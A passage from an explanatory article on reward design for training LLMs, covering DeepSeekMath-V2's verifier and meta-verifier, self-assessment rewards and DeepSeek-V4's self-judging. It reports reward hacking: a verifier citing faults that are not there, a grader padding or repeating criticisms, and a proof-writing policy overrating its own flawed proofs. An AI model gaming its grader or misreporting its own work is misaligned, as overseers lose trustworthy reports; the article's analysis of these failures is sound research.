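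This reward has a loophole. The verifier can give a flawed proof the correct score of 0 and justify it with an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied its training labels too. The verifier's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

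Because the terms are multiplied, a persuasive criticism can't make up for a completely wrong score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings. New ratings from mathematicians would be better evidence.

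*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a grader partly by rewarding how closely its criticisms matched those of people. When that reward counted only how many of the human criticisms the grader covered, the grader learned to write far too many. An F1 score, which also penalises surplus criticisms, worked at first, but in longer training the grader repeated identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

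### Rewarding the policy for admitting failure

The verifier then served as the reward model for the policy that writes proofs. At first, when the policy had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment too:

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\left(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}\right)$$

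$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ is higher the closer the policy's own score comes to the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of the self-assessment. The table gives the highest reward possible in each case:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
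| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns more if the policy admits the failure, but even an honest failure earns far less than a correct proof.

This reward can still produce an update when every proof in a group scores 0. Suppose two of eight responses admit failure and receive a reward of 0.24, while the other six claim success and receive 0. With the standard GRPO formula, the two honest responses get advantages of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update teaches the policy to recognise failure but does not indicate which failed proof came closest to succeeding.

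The reward could also favour weak attempts on problems the policy cannot solve. An attempt with an obvious error can earn 0.24, because the error is easy for the policy to admit. A serious attempt with a subtle fatal error may earn 0.12 or nothing, because the policy is less likely to detect the error. Partial credit offsets this somewhat, since a serious attempt with only minor gaps earns at least 0.38.

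### Retraining the grader on new proofs

As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore retrain the verifier in each round on proofs from the improved policy, a larger version of the retraining described earlier. Mathematicians labelled the new proofs at first, but an automatic procedure did the labelling in the last two rounds.

The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

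Repeated analysis works well when the verifier misses faults at random. If each analysis independently has a 20% chance of finding a fault, eight analyses all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 almost never do. But if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of false argument, every analysis misses it and the proof gets a score of 1. The next verifier then trains on that label, which reinforces the blind spot. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no error rate.

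The strongest evidence that the method works comes from competitions, because mathematicians graded the proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam competition, where the highest human score was 90. A policy that had only learned to deceive its verifier could not have produced these results.

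These results came from an extensive search as well as from training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This suggests a low rate of false positives, but there were only 24 problems. Shao and colleagues don't report the same search with a policy that hadn't trained against the verifier, so we can't tell how much of the result came from using the verifier as a reward.

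A comparison on 91 easier problems is less convincing. DeepSeek's model did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics tested, but DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well with it.

### One model as policy and judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are easy to verify, DeepSeek favours rule-based checks and test cases. For other tasks, it dropped reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy judges responses against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

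| Report | Tasks a program can check | Other tasks | Precaution for the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Answer checks and program tests | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Preference rewards only in the last 400 steps |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | | Verifier that grades whole proofs | Meta-verifier, and retraining on new proofs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rule-based checks and program tests | The policy as judge, with rubrics | Reinforcement learning for the judge |

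*DeepSeek-V4* calls the resulting scores highly robust and says that the method needs few human annotations, but it doesn't support these claims with a comparison to a separate reward model. The design's clear advantage is that the judge keeps learning as the policy changes. The drawback is that a model may accept the same false arguments that it tends to write. The first proof-writing policy in *DeepSeekMath-V2* showed this weakness by overrating its own proofs. Training the judge can reduce the problem, but only for errors that the training labels expose.

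### Learning from another model's probabilities

*DeepSeek-V4* also uses a method that can give a signal on failed responses without a reward model. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. This model, the student, writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. For a student $\pi$ and a specialist $\pi_T$, it minimises

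$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{preceding text})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid \text{preceding text})}\right].$$

The student can learn from every token, whether or not the final answer is correct. The target also limits how far training can move the student. If the student takes a wrong step 20% of the time and the specialist 5%, training lowers the student's rate towards 5% and no further. By contrast, training with a PRM that overrates the step keeps raising the step's probability as long as the step scores above the group's average.

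The student can still learn the specialist's errors, including any that came from the rewards used to train the specialist. DeepSeek used the method to merge specialists and doesn't present it as a fix for prompts where every sample fails.

*DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after supervised training on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning solutions written by DeepSeek's larger model. This suggests that solutions from a stronger model may help a small model more on hard prompts than step scores do. A developer whose best model fails on a problem has no stronger model of its own to supply solutions.
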